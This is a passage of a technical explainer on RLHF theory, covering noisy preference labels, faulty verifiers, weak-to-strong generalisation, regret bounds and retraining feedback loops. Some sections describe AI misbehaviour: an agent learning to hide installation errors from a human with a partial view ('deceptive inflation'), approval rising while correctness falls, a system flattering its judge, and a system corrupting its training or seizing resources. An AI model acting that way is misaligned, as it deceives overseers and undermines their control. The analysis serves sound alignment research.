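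This standard is reasonable for one judge whose comparisons are occasionally inconsistent, but it is weaker when the judge is a population, because "does better" then means winning more votes. In the Pell Grant example, leaving out the grant meets Christiano's standard simply because 80% of people prefer it omitted.

Still, this may be due more to the comparisons than to the equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz et al. for people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1. If each person judges one pair, then for any method there are populations in which the best possible average reward is about s/2 times what the method achieves. Here s is a large number that measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. The Nash equilibrium's worst-case ratio matches this limit, while the Borda winner's is at least about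 s and at most of order s².

The equilibrium therefore has the best worst-case guarantee that such data allow, but that guarantee may be poor. Asking each person for more than one comparison could help more than improving the algorithm. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in the population, under certain assumptions about their preferences. A developer could then choose openly whether to prioritise average reward, the interests of the worst-off group or another aim.

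## What happens when the judge is wrong?

Random mistakes by a judge weaken the learned preferences but usually leave their order intact, so more data can make up for them. Consistent mistakes give training the wrong target, and more data only makes the model fit that target more closely. A model can sometimes outperform the judge who trained it, depending on how easily it can reproduce the judge's mistakes.

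### Flipping labels at random

Suppose again that 73% of people prefer A to B, but annotators click the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. The recorded share for A is then 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 64%. The estimated reward gap shrinks from 0.99 to 0.57, but A still ranks first.

A flip rate of ε turns a true share p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is below one half, this moves every share towards one half but never past it. The same formula applies to an answer's average win rate, so a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count keeps the same ranking if it has enough data.

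Noise shrinks the gaps for strong preferences proportionally more than for mild ones, so no adjustment of the KL penalty fully makes up for it. If 99% of people prefer A, the gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35, and a unanimous preference produces a gap of only 1.39. A developer who knows the flip rate, here 20%, can recover the true preference rate of 0.73 from the observed 0.638 by calculating (0.638 − 0.2)/0.6. But estimating the gap as precisely as without noise then takes about 3.3 times as many verdicts.

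All this holds only if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 40% of the people who prefer A choose B by mistake, perhaps because B sounds more confident, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Only 29% of the labels are wrong, but A's share falls to 44%, so B comes first. If annotators instead flipped 29% of all labels at random, A's share would be 60%.

### A guarantee for noisy preferences

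*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a guarantee for a family of methods that includes DPO and IPO. Error is the share of new pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. The setting has two kinds of prompt and two possible answers, one right for each kind. The network represents each prompt as a vector of d numbers, and the vectors for each kind form a cluster on a sphere. γ measures how tight the clusters are.

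Suppose random mistakes flip each of N labels with probability ε, and

ε ≤ ½ − K · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

If the clusters are also far enough apart, then with high probability the error after a limited amount of training is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

where K and c are unspecified constants. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second formula, so noise below the threshold leaves the bound unchanged. This is plausible because, early in training, random flips shorten the average gradient step by the factor 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. At a flip rate of one half, the expected error is exactly 50%.

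The threshold depends heavily on the data. If γ is 0.2 and we set K to 1 for illustration, the guarantee holds for flip rates up to 17% with 10,000 labels and up to 38% with 100,000. With looser clusters, at γ = 0.1, 10,000 labels are too few for any guarantee even if none are wrong, and with 100,000 the guarantee holds up to 27%. Such flip rates are realistic, since Im and Li cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noisy.

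The theorem covers only short training, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. A network trained for much longer may start to memorise the wrong labels. Im and Li checked the cluster assumption on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the vectors had nearly equal lengths and pointed in nearly the same direction as their cluster's average. But they used statements expressing a particular attitude or its opposite, which are much easier to tell apart than two long answers of similar quality.

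### Training with a faulty verifier

In many recent training runs, the judge is a verifier, a program or model that checks each answer and gives it a reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) corrupted a reliable verifier to see how much error training tolerates. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They then scored it on 90 other problems using uncorrupted test results. The score is roughly the share of tests passed.

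Each time a prompt came up in the main experiment, the verifier had a fixed probability of reversing every test result for all the answers to that prompt. Without errors, the model scored 0.890 late in training, up from 0.487 before training. Error rates of 5% to 20% changed the late score by less than one percentage point. The score fell by 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much more from 40% upwards. Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in them. At an error rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

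The training algorithm helps explain this tolerance. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Reversing every reward in the group, from r to 1 − r, flips the sign of each adjusted reward. If this happens with probability p, the adjusted rewards are on average 1 − 2p times their correct values. At p = 0.2, the average gradient therefore points the same way but has 60% of its correct length, apart from the effects of GRPO's limits on large updates.

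Errors on single answers are more disruptive than errors that reverse the verdicts for a whole group. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct. If the verifier marks them all wrong, they are still tied, so the model learns nothing from them. But if it fails only one, that answer's adjusted reward is −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. At an error rate of 10% per answer, 57% of groups contain at least one such mistake. These false differences cancel on average, but they make the gradient noisier.

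Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of error at the same rate of 10%:

| What the verifier reverses | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for all answers to a prompt | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all answers to a prompt | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for a single answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Individual results, independently | 0.852 | 0.864 |

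The last three rows rest on only one or two runs per model, so the exact order is uncertain. A fixed penalty for failing to present the code properly was always applied correctly, so some of the improvement may be in formatting rather than programming. In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the best score was 0.600 without errors and 0.603 with a 30% error rate.

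In all these controlled experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time. They did not test a verifier that always makes the same mistake about the same kind of answer.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Real judges' errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors by using language models to judge medical, legal and financial answers. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The study shares three authors with the Python experiments, so the two are not independent.

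The researchers had no perfect verdicts to compare against, so they measured each judge's agreement with three leading models. Their measure, F1, is high if most of the criteria a judge marks as met are met, and if the judge finds most of the criteria that are met. The same three models scored the trained models, so the study could not detect biases that those three models share with the judges. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts by one of the three models and found no errors.

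Training against a very weak judge could make a model worse. LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54 as a judge on the hard medical questions, and training against it left the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, well below its starting level. Among better judges, F1 did not reliably predict how well training worked. Gemma 4 31B, with an F1 of 0.83, and the cheaper Gemma 4 26B, with 0.76, led to the same final score. But when Qwen3 8B judged its own answers, also with an F1 of about 0.76, training left it worse than before.

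Across all three fields, always using Gemma 4 26B as the judge gave results about one point below those of the best judge tested. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer could not have counted on such a small gap in advance.

One possible reason is that GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A judge that wrongly marks a criterion as met in all eight answers does no harm, because every reward rises equally. A judge that makes this mistake only in the four longest answers is wrong half as often, but it teaches the model to write longer answers. Plesner and colleagues point out that F1 doesn't measure these relative rewards, but they did not determine which errors caused the failures.

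### A judge who sees only part of what happened

As with the biased thermometers, more data cannot correct a consistent mistake. A may be better than B, but with an advantage so hard to see that only 40% of people choose it. After 10,000 verdicts, the 95% interval for the gap between A and B would be −0.45 to −0.37, and we would be very confident, wrongly, that B is better.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse one cause of such mistakes, which is that the human sees only part of what a system did. Let s be the full course of events, G(s) its true return (the sum of its rewards), and O(s) what the human sees of it. The human forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might explain the observation. The apparent return is

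G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

with the sum running over all s′. The theory assumes that people compare apparent returns with the usual logistic probabilities. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic, since real judges are likely to do worse.

Naive RLHF doesn't account for the difference between what happened and what the human saw. Let G_obs measure how good a course of events looks to the human. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same course of events looks the same every time, naive RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant. It therefore maximises the policy's average G_obs.

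In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and has three options:

- It can stop, for a total return of 1.
- It can try to install a software package called CUDA. The return is 11 if this succeeds and −4 if it fails.
- It can try to install CUDA with error messages switched off. Success still gives 11, but failure gives −5, because the human dislikes hidden failures.

The human sees only a log, which looks the same whether the agent stopped or had a hidden failure. If the human assigns probability h to a hidden failure, both cases have an apparent return of −5h + (1 − h) = 1 − 6h. The table shows the average returns in two situations.

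| Agent's choice | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install openly, but the human rates hiding the errors highest. Naive RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide them, even though the human already assigns a hidden failure a probability of one half. That probability, h, would have to exceed five sixths to prevent this. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better to the human than the best policy does and the human overestimates it more.

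When an installation is unlikely to succeed and the human is very suspicious, the agent's best choice is to stop, but the human takes the resulting short log as a sign of probable failure. Naive RLHF then trains the agent to attempt the installation, even though it will probably fail where the human can see it. This is overjustification, in which the policy accepts a lower true return so that the human underestimates that return less.

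If the learned policy looks better than the best policy but is truly worse, the gap between apparent and true return must be larger for the learned policy. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the learned policy must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same mistaken comparisons.

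A human who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be misled. If the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors hidden and the log has no mention of CUDA, the installation must have failed. This human would therefore set h to 1 and correctly judge how bad hiding errors is.

### Modelling what the human believes

Developers could try to correct for the human's limited view. If they know exactly what the human believes after each observation and have unlimited comparisons, they can work out the return the human expects from every observation, up to a constant.

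Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return, again up to a constant, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

ker B contains every change to the returns that leaves all the human's expectations the same. im Γ contains every pattern of returns that rewards for individual states can produce. The condition means that zero is the only element in both sets.

The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off. If the human considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the return of one and subtracting 100 from the return of the other leaves all the human's choices unchanged. Even a learning method that models the human perfectly could therefore infer a return that strongly favours switching off error messages. In a similar example, where the agent can install a package silently or with a long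 log, the condition holds and the human's comparisons determine the true return.

Lang and colleagues modelled a simulated human's beliefs in four settings where naive RLHF failed to find the best policy. This led to the best policy in three of them, but the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain.

They also prove that when the condition holds, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred return. Developers would still have to find out what real people believe, but beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system.

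### When approval rises without correctness

Real people make similar mistakes. In an early experiment that Amodei, Christiano and Ray published in 2017, evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. Lang and colleagues also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) as part of the evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have limited information or time.

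The more recent Python experiments also compare approval with correctness, although the judges were language models rather than people. Each judge read the code and predicted whether each test would pass, instead of running the tests. When the judge had 4 billion parameters, its approval kept rising during training, while the score on the real tests peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. When the judge had 30 billion parameters, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 achieved by training with the real tests.

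Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's approvals were wrong. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once. They also measured approval on the training problems and correctness on the validation problems, so the decline is consistent with overoptimisation but doesn't prove it.

### Can a student be better than its judge?

A model may not learn all of a judge's consistent mistakes. Researchers study this as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns et al. found in 2023 that strong language models trained this way consistently outperformed the weaker models.

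Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on the improvement:

|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C · √(disagreement between them)

Yao and colleagues show that the error of a student trained on a teacher's labels differs from the teacher's error by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. They measure both errors and the disagreement by KL divergence. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has the same error, so it has to disagree to do better. But training on the teacher's labels reduces disagreement, and cutting the disagreement to a quarter halves the largest improvement the bound allows. Yao and colleagues therefore warn against training the student too long. The bound also allows the student to be worse than the teacher, so it doesn't show when disagreement helps.

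Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify two ways a student model can outperform the weaker teacher that labelled its training data. The student can get right some cases that the teacher labelled wrongly (pseudolabel correction), and it can do well on cases that the teacher did not label (coverage expansion).

One test used film reviews and a crude teacher, which labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. But a student that represents the meaning of a whole review cannot easily copy the teacher's mistakes, because a favourable review that mentions a "horrible" villain resembles other favourable reviews, many of which the teacher labelled correctly.

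### Correcting wrong labels

The theory makes this precise with two assumptions. The student must be robust, which means it usually gives the same label to neighbouring cases, such as paraphrases of one review. The data must also satisfy an expansion condition with a constant c. Whenever a set of cases that the student could get right makes up a large enough share of the correctly labelled cases, the set's neighbours must include at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled cases.

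A robust student that is right about the correctly labelled cases is then also right about many of their wrongly labelled neighbours. Let α be the teacher's error rate within one class, which must be below one half, and D the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher. If the student treats all neighbours alike, then under some further limits on D and c,

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

Without expansion, c is zero and the bound is the sum of the disagreement and the teacher's error. For negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time, D was 0.12 and the estimated c was 0.85. The formula gives a bound of 9%, and a tighter version gives 5%. The student's error was at most 4% in five runs, well below the teacher's. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the estimated c was 0.50. The bound was 37% and the student's error reached 35%, so the student did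 not improve on the teacher.

### Extending to unlabelled cases

For cases without a label, the theory needs expansion towards both the correctly and the wrongly labelled cases. With the same c for both and a fully robust student, the error on unlabelled cases is at most

(D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

or a minimum q, if that is larger. (The expansion condition applies only to groups of cases above this size.) Suppose c is 1, the teacher is wrong 20% of the time and the student disagrees with it 23% of the time. The formula then gives 5%. In the film-review test, the student's error on unlabelled reviews was at most 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

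Both bounds have versions for students that treat most, but not all, neighbours alike. The expansion values are less certain because finding the exact worst case is impractical. Lang and colleagues estimated them by training several students and generating paraphrases with language models.

The theory is less encouraging when a judge is wrong about a whole family of similar cases. In the CUDA example with h = 0.5, the human overrates every hidden failure, so these cases have no correctly judged neighbours of the same kind. The expansion condition then gives no reason to expect the student to avoid the mistake.

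### Why accuracy doesn't settle a supervisor's value

Whether a student inherits an error also depends on what it can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for squared loss and linear students. In the simplest case, the student can represent only some directions of variation in the data. It learns the part of the teacher's error that lies in these directions and filters out the rest:

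student's error = A + (the part of the teacher's squared error that the student can represent)

Here A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels.

In their example, the teacher's average squared error is 5 in both worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We get these numbers if A is 2 and the teacher's error consists of two parts, 4 and 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

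The most accurate teacher is not always the best one to learn from. With several teachers, weighting them by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, relative to the error the student could avoid. The theorem doesn't cover language models trained on rubrics, but it may help explain why two judges with similar agreement could produce very different models.

A developer also cannot always choose the right teacher by looking at predictions alone. Li and Cai construct two scenarios in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, but the true answers differ. A student trained on one of the teachers has a squared error 1 higher than that teacher's in one scenario and 3 lower in the other. No method can distinguish the scenarios without correct labels, so in at least one of them, any method will be wrong at least half the time about whether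 training helps.

A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose between teachers. The number needed grows with the number of unresolved independent differences between the students trained on each teacher's labels, which is at most one fewer than the number of teachers. It does not grow with the size of the student's representation. These results hold only when the student's predictions depend linearly on its training labels, so they apply to training a final layer on fixed features but not to fine-tuning a whole network.

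## Does collecting new judgements during training restore the guarantees?

With new judgements collected during training, a model no longer depends on old judgements of answers it has stopped giving. Under suitable assumptions, the total loss from learning this way stays small even if the examples keep changing. But the strongest results require the judge's standards to stay fixed. If the model's outputs change what the judge wants, repeated retraining can converge to a poor result or fail to converge.

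### Regret bounds for changing examples

In each round of online learning, the learner commits to a model, receives an example, incurs a loss and updates the model. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in some comparison class.

For convex losses, gradient descent has a regret of at most DG√T after T rounds. Here D is the greatest distance between two allowed settings of the parameters, and G is the greatest length of a gradient. To prove this, let u be any fixed setting and g the gradient in round t. After a step of size γ,

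‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2γ g·(θₜ − u) + γ²G²

By convexity, g·(θₜ − u) is at least the learner's loss in that round minus u's loss. When we sum over the rounds, all the squared distances cancel except the first and last, so the regret is at most D²/(2γ) + γG²T/2. Choosing γ = D/(G√T) makes this bound DG√T. The proof doesn't assume that the examples come from any distribution.

A learner can have low regret and still perform poorly. If the targets alternate between 0 and 1, a learner that always predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time. Its regret for absolute error is zero, because no fixed prediction does better.

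In *Online guarantees and AI control* (2015), Paul Christiano prefers this kind of guarantee to the usual one, which covers new examples from the training distribution, because data collected after training normally come from a different distribution. He also explains why regret can be much larger when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. If the learner sees how every candidate would have done in each round, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 7 for 1,000 candidates. If it sees only how its chosen candidate did, regret generally grows in proportion to the number of candidates, because the learner has to try each one.

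Comparisons fall between these cases. One verdict tests every candidate reward model, because each model assigns that verdict a probability. But it tests them only on the two answers compared, so answers the policy never gives remain untested.

A bound on total loss also doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular decision. Suppose a predictor beats people by one point on each of 1,000 trivial details. It could then do 10 points worse than them on each of 100 important decisions and still match their total. Christiano proposes adding simple modifications of the predictor to the comparison class, such as a person who consults it but can overrule it, though he says he finds this unsatisfying.

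### The low-stakes argument

In 2021, Christiano used a regret bound to argue that finding a good objective is most of the problem when no single decision matters much. Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row, and compare it with an aligned model, meaning a similarly capable one that does what people want. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at decision t and then behaves like the aligned model for ever after. Two more quantities describe the situation:

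- ρ is the largest possible difference between Uₜ(y) and Uₜ(y′), so it limits how much one decision can cost.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k.

Christiano claims that, with a perfect objective, the system's total utility falls short of the aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T. The argument has four steps. In them, yₜ is the system's output and y*ₜ is the aligned model's.

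1. Aligned decisions throughout would give a utility of U₁(y*₁). The system actually achieves U_T(y_T).
2. Outputting yₜ and then switching to the aligned model gives Uₜ(yₜ). This is the same course of events as the one that Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) describes, so the two are equal.
3. The total shortfall is therefore the sum of Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all the decisions.
4. This sum is the regret of an online learner whose loss in each round varies by at most ρ. If the loss is convex, SGD keeps it within order ρk√T. Christiano goes through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to work in much the same way.

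With a million decisions, a loss of at most 1 unit each and a delay of 10, the bound is about 10,000 units, ignoring the constant, or 1% of the million units that could be lost. With a delay of 1,000, the bound equals the maximum possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

The convexity assumption fails for neural networks, as Christiano acknowledges. He argues that poor optimisation would hurt the aligned model as well, so the fair comparison is with the best model that SGD can learn. He adds that any satisfactory method of alignment already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it relies on an unproven assumption about which models SGD can find. The aligned model in the argument also changes from one decision to the next, whereas the usual bound is for a fixed u. In the proof above, a moving u adds a term proportional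 to √T times the total distance it moves.

The small-stakes assumption is more restrictive. If a system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, so the bound is useless. Christiano treats such catastrophes as a separate problem.

A bad objective isn't safe when stakes are small, either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still get steadily worse if people couldn't understand the steps. In the argument, only the assumption of a perfect objective rules this out, but nobody can compute Uₜ, because some consequences take years to appear. He therefore lowers the goal to doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what one can know at the time.

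### Why sampling from the current policy can fail

The formal results for RLHF replace the perfect objective with comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, the policy answers a prompt twice, the judge picks the better answer, and training continues on all the judgements so far. With the DPO loss, this method is called online DPO.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can fail for a very long time, even with only two possible answers. If the KL penalty weight β is below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which every policy from the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds may fall short of the optimum by at least 1/8. The chance of this does not shrink as β gets smaller. The failure can last about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

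The reason is that the policy may never try the better answer. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, but the reference model gives A only once in a million times. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives A 99.8% of the time. But training that draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy will compare B with itself for about half a million rounds, on average, before A turns up.

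### One extra term in the DPO loss

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) makes two changes to online DPO. It takes one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference model, and it adds one term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ)

The sum runs over all answers ỹ that the reference model has supplied so far, and α sets the strength of the term. Minimising this loss makes those answers less likely and shifts probability to other answers.

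In the example, every policy has the same DPO loss as long as the judge has only compared B with itself, so training on that loss doesn't make the policy more likely to try A. The new term does, because it lowers the probability of B and so raises that of A. Once the judge has compared A with B, training on the DPO loss makes the preferred answer more likely.

This is a form of optimism, a standard reinforcement learning principle of acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. By the identity behind DPO, the optimal policy's β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y) − β log Z, where β log Z is the highest value that the regularised objective can reach. Making the reference model's answers less likely therefore amounts to assuming that this value is higher, and hence that better answers exist elsewhere. The policy receives a high reward if the assumption is right, and the new comparisons correct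 the assumption if it is wrong.

With T comparisons, and leaving out some logarithmic factors, the shortfall of the best policy found along the way is at most of the order of

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) / T )

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of the rewards, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V/β limits how far any of their log-probabilities can be from the reference model's. C is the coverability of the class. It is the smallest number for which some distribution gives every answer at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. In the two-answer example C is at most 2, whereas the coverage of the reference model alone would bring in a factor of up to a million.

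For long answers, C may be enormous unless the candidate policies resemble each other. Because of the factor e^(2R), raising R from 1 to 5 also multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 9 million, before counting the effect of V + R. Xie and colleagues note that every earlier guarantee for the Bradley–Terry model contains an exponential factor like this.

The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the regularised optimum and that training minimises the loss exactly in every round. The new term makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. In theory XPO needs fewer comparisons, and in a preliminary experiment it matched other online versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

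### What logarithmic regret leaves out

Later work achieves total regret that grows only like log T. The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which makes each round's shortfall proportional to the squared error, as in preference games. If the error after t comparisons is 1/√t, the squared errors add up to about 14 over a million rounds, while the errors themselves add up to about 2,000.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove a bound of this kind for comparisons, with KL divergence or any of several other measures of how far the policy has moved. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of answers about which the data say little. For rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret is at most of the order of

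(1/β) · c · log(NT/δ) · d

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension, d, measures how often new comparisons can expose disagreements between candidates that earlier comparisons left open.

The factor c depends on the divergence. From the definition, c is 1 for the usual KL penalty. For forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, c is the largest ratio of an optimal policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. This ratio can be huge when the reference model rarely gives a good answer that the optimal policy favours.

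The label "logarithmic" hides several other things:

- **The size of the model.** A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log N is about 11 billion. With β = 0.1 and d = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until there are over 100 billion comparisons.
- **The dimension d.** For linear rewards it can itself grow like log T, which makes the product grow like the square of log T.
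- **The target.** Regret here means the shortfall from the KL-regularised optimum, which still gives worse answers some of the time unless β is very small. A policy with no regret does the same.
- **The computation.** Finding the bonus requires a search in every round for the candidates that disagree most. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be expensive, and propose a second algorithm that avoids it.

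### Why greedy sampling can suffice

Most developers use no exploration bonus. They sample from the regularised optimum for the latest reward model, or an approximation to it. Theorists call this greedy sampling. According to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026), Wu et al. proved in 2025 that greedy sampling also has logarithmic regret.

The KL penalty explains how that is possible. If every fitted reward lies between −B and B, the sampling policy always gives each answer at least e^(−2B/β) times the reference model's probability. Greedy sampling can therefore still produce any answer that the reference model can. This is consistent with the failure of online DPO, because the factor shrinks quickly as β falls. With B = 1, it is about 1/7 for β = 1 but about one in 500 million for β = 0.1.

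Kang then asks more narrowly how much reward we would lose by always taking the answer that the fitted reward model ranks first. The expected total reward lost stays below a fixed limit, however long training runs, if two conditions hold. First, the true reward must belong to a compact class of candidates, which roughly means that finitely many of them approximate all the rest. Second, under every candidate, the best answer must beat each alternative by at least some fixed margin.

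Because of the margin, a candidate that ranks the wrong answer first must differ from the truth by at least a fixed amount, so it predicts verdicts worse by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a candidate fits n comparisons best falls exponentially with n, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

That sum can be very large. For pairwise comparisons, the limit contains a factor of e^(8B/β), which is about 3,000 for B = 1 and β = 1 and about 5 × 10³⁴ for B = 1 and β = 0.1. If all the comparisons come from the reference model instead, this factor disappears. The theorem therefore explains why greedy methods can work, but gives no reason to think fresh comparisons are better than a fixed set.

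The assumption of a margin is also hard to accept for open-ended prompts, where the best reply usually has paraphrases that are almost as good. Kang interprets the margin as a difference users would notice between the candidate responses. In a simulation with six possible responses, greedy sampling nearly always identified the best one well before round 100. But Kang chose a problem with a clear margin, and the simulation illustrates the theorem without meeting its conditions, because the fitted class included a reward function under which all the responses tie.

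### When no candidate reward is right

All these theorems assume that the true reward, or the policy it implies, is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and answers, of the best candidate reward function. For single answers, the regret is then at most of the order of

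(1/β) · ( log(NT/δ) · d + Tζ² )

The second term grows in proportion to T, so collecting new judgements can't lower the bound on average loss per decision below about ζ²/β. With β = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, this floor is 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.01 and the same ζ, it is 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. For tasks with H successive decisions, the corresponding term contains H³.

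These results use noisy numerical scores, not comparisons. The algorithm also needs the value of ζ, although Hong and colleagues outline how to run it with several guesses when ζ is unknown. Because ζ is a worst case over every possible answer, modelling just one kind of gibberish badly is enough to make it large.

### When an output can influence the judge

So far, we have assumed that the judge's opinion of any given answer stays the same. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano distinguishes two ways a system can choose outputs when the judge reveals a scoring rule afterwards. The system can predict the rule and choose the output that scores best under it. Or it can predict how each output would affect the rule, and choose the output that would score best under the rule that results from it.

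Suppose a judge would score a plain answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, but reading the flattering answer improves the judge's mood and raises those scores to 0.95 and 0.90. The plain answer scores higher in either mood, so a system of the first kind gives it. A system of the second kind compares the score each answer would receive if given, which is 0.70 for the plain answer and 0.90 for the flattering one, so it gives the flattering answer.

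Each way of choosing has its own regret bound. The first bound holds for any fixed sequence of scoring rules, and the second for any fixed sequence of mappings from outputs to rules. The first does not reward a system for changing its judge, and Christiano considers it usually easier to achieve and more useful for controlling AI systems.

Standard training doesn't automatically provide the first kind. Policy-gradient training on live verdicts reinforces answers according to the scores they received, including any part of a score due to flattery. A reward model fitted beforehand can't change in response to the policy during a round of training. But if people's standards have shifted by the next round, the reward model fitted to their new verdicts will reflect the shift.

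### Retraining towards a moving target

Perdomo et al. studied this feedback loop in 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. In a simple example, a model outputs one number, and the target then becomes 1 plus half that output. A model that starts at 0 and is retrained fully on each new target outputs 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. An output of 2 is called a stable point because the target is then also 2, so retraining changes nothing.

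If the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the outputs are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. A stable point exists at −5, but each retraining increases the model's distance from it by 20%.

The general condition involves three quantities:

- s is the most that the examples shift, on average, per unit of change in the model.
- L is the most that the gradient of the loss changes per unit of change in an example.
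- m is the smallest curvature of the loss, which must be positive.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if sL/m is below 1, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most sL/m. Moving the model by a distance of 1 changes the gradient by at most sL, which moves the minimum of a loss with curvature m by at most sL/m. For the squared loss with the factor of ½, L and m are both 1, so the condition is that s is below 1.

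A similar calculation applies to a policy with a KL penalty. Suppose readers tire of whichever answer they see more often, so that the reward of A minus that of B is 0.5 × (share of B − share of A). The reference model gives both answers equally often, and after each round developers set the policy to the exact optimum for the latest rewards. With β = 1, a policy that starts at 60% A moves to 47%, then 51%, and settles at 50%. With β = 0.1, it moves to 27%, 91%, 2% and 99%, and keeps alternating between nearly all B and nearly all A. In this example, the policy always converges if β is above 0.25.

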